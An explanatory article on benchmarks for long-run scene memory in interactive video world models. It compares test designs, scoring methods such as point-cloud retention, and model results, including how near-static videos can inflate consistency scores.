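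| Benchmark | Test cases | Length of run | Routes that return to a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldScore | 3,000 | 2–10 s | None |
| WBench | 289 | 10–45 s | 23 |
| WorldMark | 500 | 20, 40 or 60 s | 6 |
| WorldRoamBench | More than 1,000 | 10–60 s | Yes, number not listed |
| LongWM-Bench | 300 | 60–180 s | 150 |

An automatic test has to determine whether the camera came back to the same view. An earlier benchmark called MIND sends the camera out and back with mirrored key presses, then compares frames from matching points on the two halves of the trip. Xu, Sui and colleagues (2026) object in *WorldRoamBench* that this works only if the model carries out every command exactly. If the camera turns 90 degrees left but only 80 degrees back, objects in the middle of a 1,280-pixel-wide picture can be more than 100 pixels out of place. A pixel comparison would then show a difference even if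 the room hadn't changed.

Xu and colleagues instead cut each video at the point where the camera starts to return. They reconstruct the scene in each half as a cloud of 3D points, align the two clouds, and measure the distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other. Even two reconstructions of an unchanged scene won't match perfectly, so they also split each cloud into two random halves and measure how far apart those are. If $\sigma$ is the average distance between the halves of the first cloud and $\delta$ the average distance from the first cloud to the second, the score for retention is

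$$S_{\text{ret}} = \min\left(1, \frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)$$

If $\sigma$ is 2 centimetres and $\delta$ is 5, retention is 0.4. The researchers then repeat the calculation starting from the second cloud, to detect things that weren't there before. The first score falls if a castle disappears, and the second falls if a new one appears where there was only sky.

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is high only if both are high. Scores of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.55, while their ordinary average is 0.65.

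This handles inaccurate steering well, but it only measures shape, so a white wall that turned blue would not lower the score. In third-person videos, a vision-language model also checks whether the main character has stayed the same, which covers some changes in appearance. The geometric score also can't rank about a fifth of the first-person cases against each other, because in each of them the two clouds matched as closely as the method can measure.

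Xu and colleagues tested more than ten models, including Genie 3. As runs got longer, memory declined more sharply than picture quality or response to controls, and most models were poor at retaining scenes they had already shown.

Scores from runs of different lengths aren't directly comparable. Xu and colleagues measure drift as the drop from the best three-second stretch of a video to the worst, because some models collapse in the middle and partly recover. A longer video contains more stretches, so this drop tends to be larger. A 120-second run of Genie 4 could therefore look worse than a 60-second run of Genie 3 even if Genie 4 is no less stable.

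### Longer runs and misleading scores

LongWM-Bench comes closest to testing what the two-minute claim seems to mean. In half of its 300 tasks, the camera leaves a place and returns, sometimes several times. Wang and colleagues compare the view on each return with the first view and with the view on the previous return. They compare features that a neural network extracts from the images, so a small difference in camera angle matters less than it would in a pixel comparison.

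The table shows 7 of the 12 models tested, with scores out of 100. The second column measures how stable the main subject looks throughout the video, and the last shows the share of camera-turning commands that the model carried out correctly.

| Model | Stable subject | Match with first view | Match with previous return | Correct camera turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyra 2.0 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 86.8 | 95.9 |
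| Cosmos 3 | 82.2 | 79.3 | 82.6 | 23.6 |
| Alaya-EVOKE | 78.0 | 69.5 | 77.3 | 42.7 |
| HappyOyster | 76.8 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 93.3 |
| LingBot-World-v2 | 76.3 | 46.4 | 52.7 | 88.2 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | 79.4 | 24.8 | 34.7 | 90.2 |
| Genie 3 | 76.7 | – | – | – |

Lyra 2.0 and Matrix-Game 2.0 have the same score for keeping a subject stable, but Lyra is far better at keeping places the same when the camera returns to them. A viewer who doesn't check those returns could easily think the two models are equally consistent.

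Ten of the eleven models with memory scores matched the previous return better than the first view. This fits WorldMemBench's results for repeated returns.

Cosmos 3's high memory score calls for more caution because the model carried out less than a quarter of the camera turns correctly and produced the least motion of any model. If the camera hardly moves, the place never fully leaves the view, so the test requires little memory. Wang and colleagues therefore also rank the models using only returns in which the estimated camera position was suitable.

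*MemoBench* (2026) found the same problem in a 360-clip test of objects that disappear and reappear. Models without direct camera control got inflated consistency scores because their videos were almost static. Models that followed a camera path weren't reliable either, and no model scored above 0.6 for making objects reappear.

The effect of longer runs is less clear. For one model, Echo-WM, the match between successive returns fell from 72.7 in tasks of 60 to 90 seconds to 49.1 in tasks of 150 to 180 seconds, but the match with the first view was close to 58 in both groups. The longer tasks also used different scenes and routes, so the extra time may not be the only reason for the drop.

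To check the automatic scores, Wang and colleagues had three people rate videos from 40 of the tasks. The human and automatic rankings of ten models agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.94 for the match with the first view. This is good evidence that the benchmark ranks better models above worse ones, but weaker evidence about individual runs. The score compares whole views, so it might barely change if one passenger in a crowd became someone else.

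Genie 3 has no memory scores on LongWM-Bench because Google limited its sessions to 60 seconds when Wang and colleagues tested it. Its score for keeping the subject stable can't replace them, as the scores of Lyra 2.0 and Matrix-Game 2.0 show. Google now allows three-minute sessions, so researchers could run the full set of tasks on Genie 3. They could also test Genie 4 on the tasks that last up to two minutes, and 150 two-minute runs would cost about $1,815.
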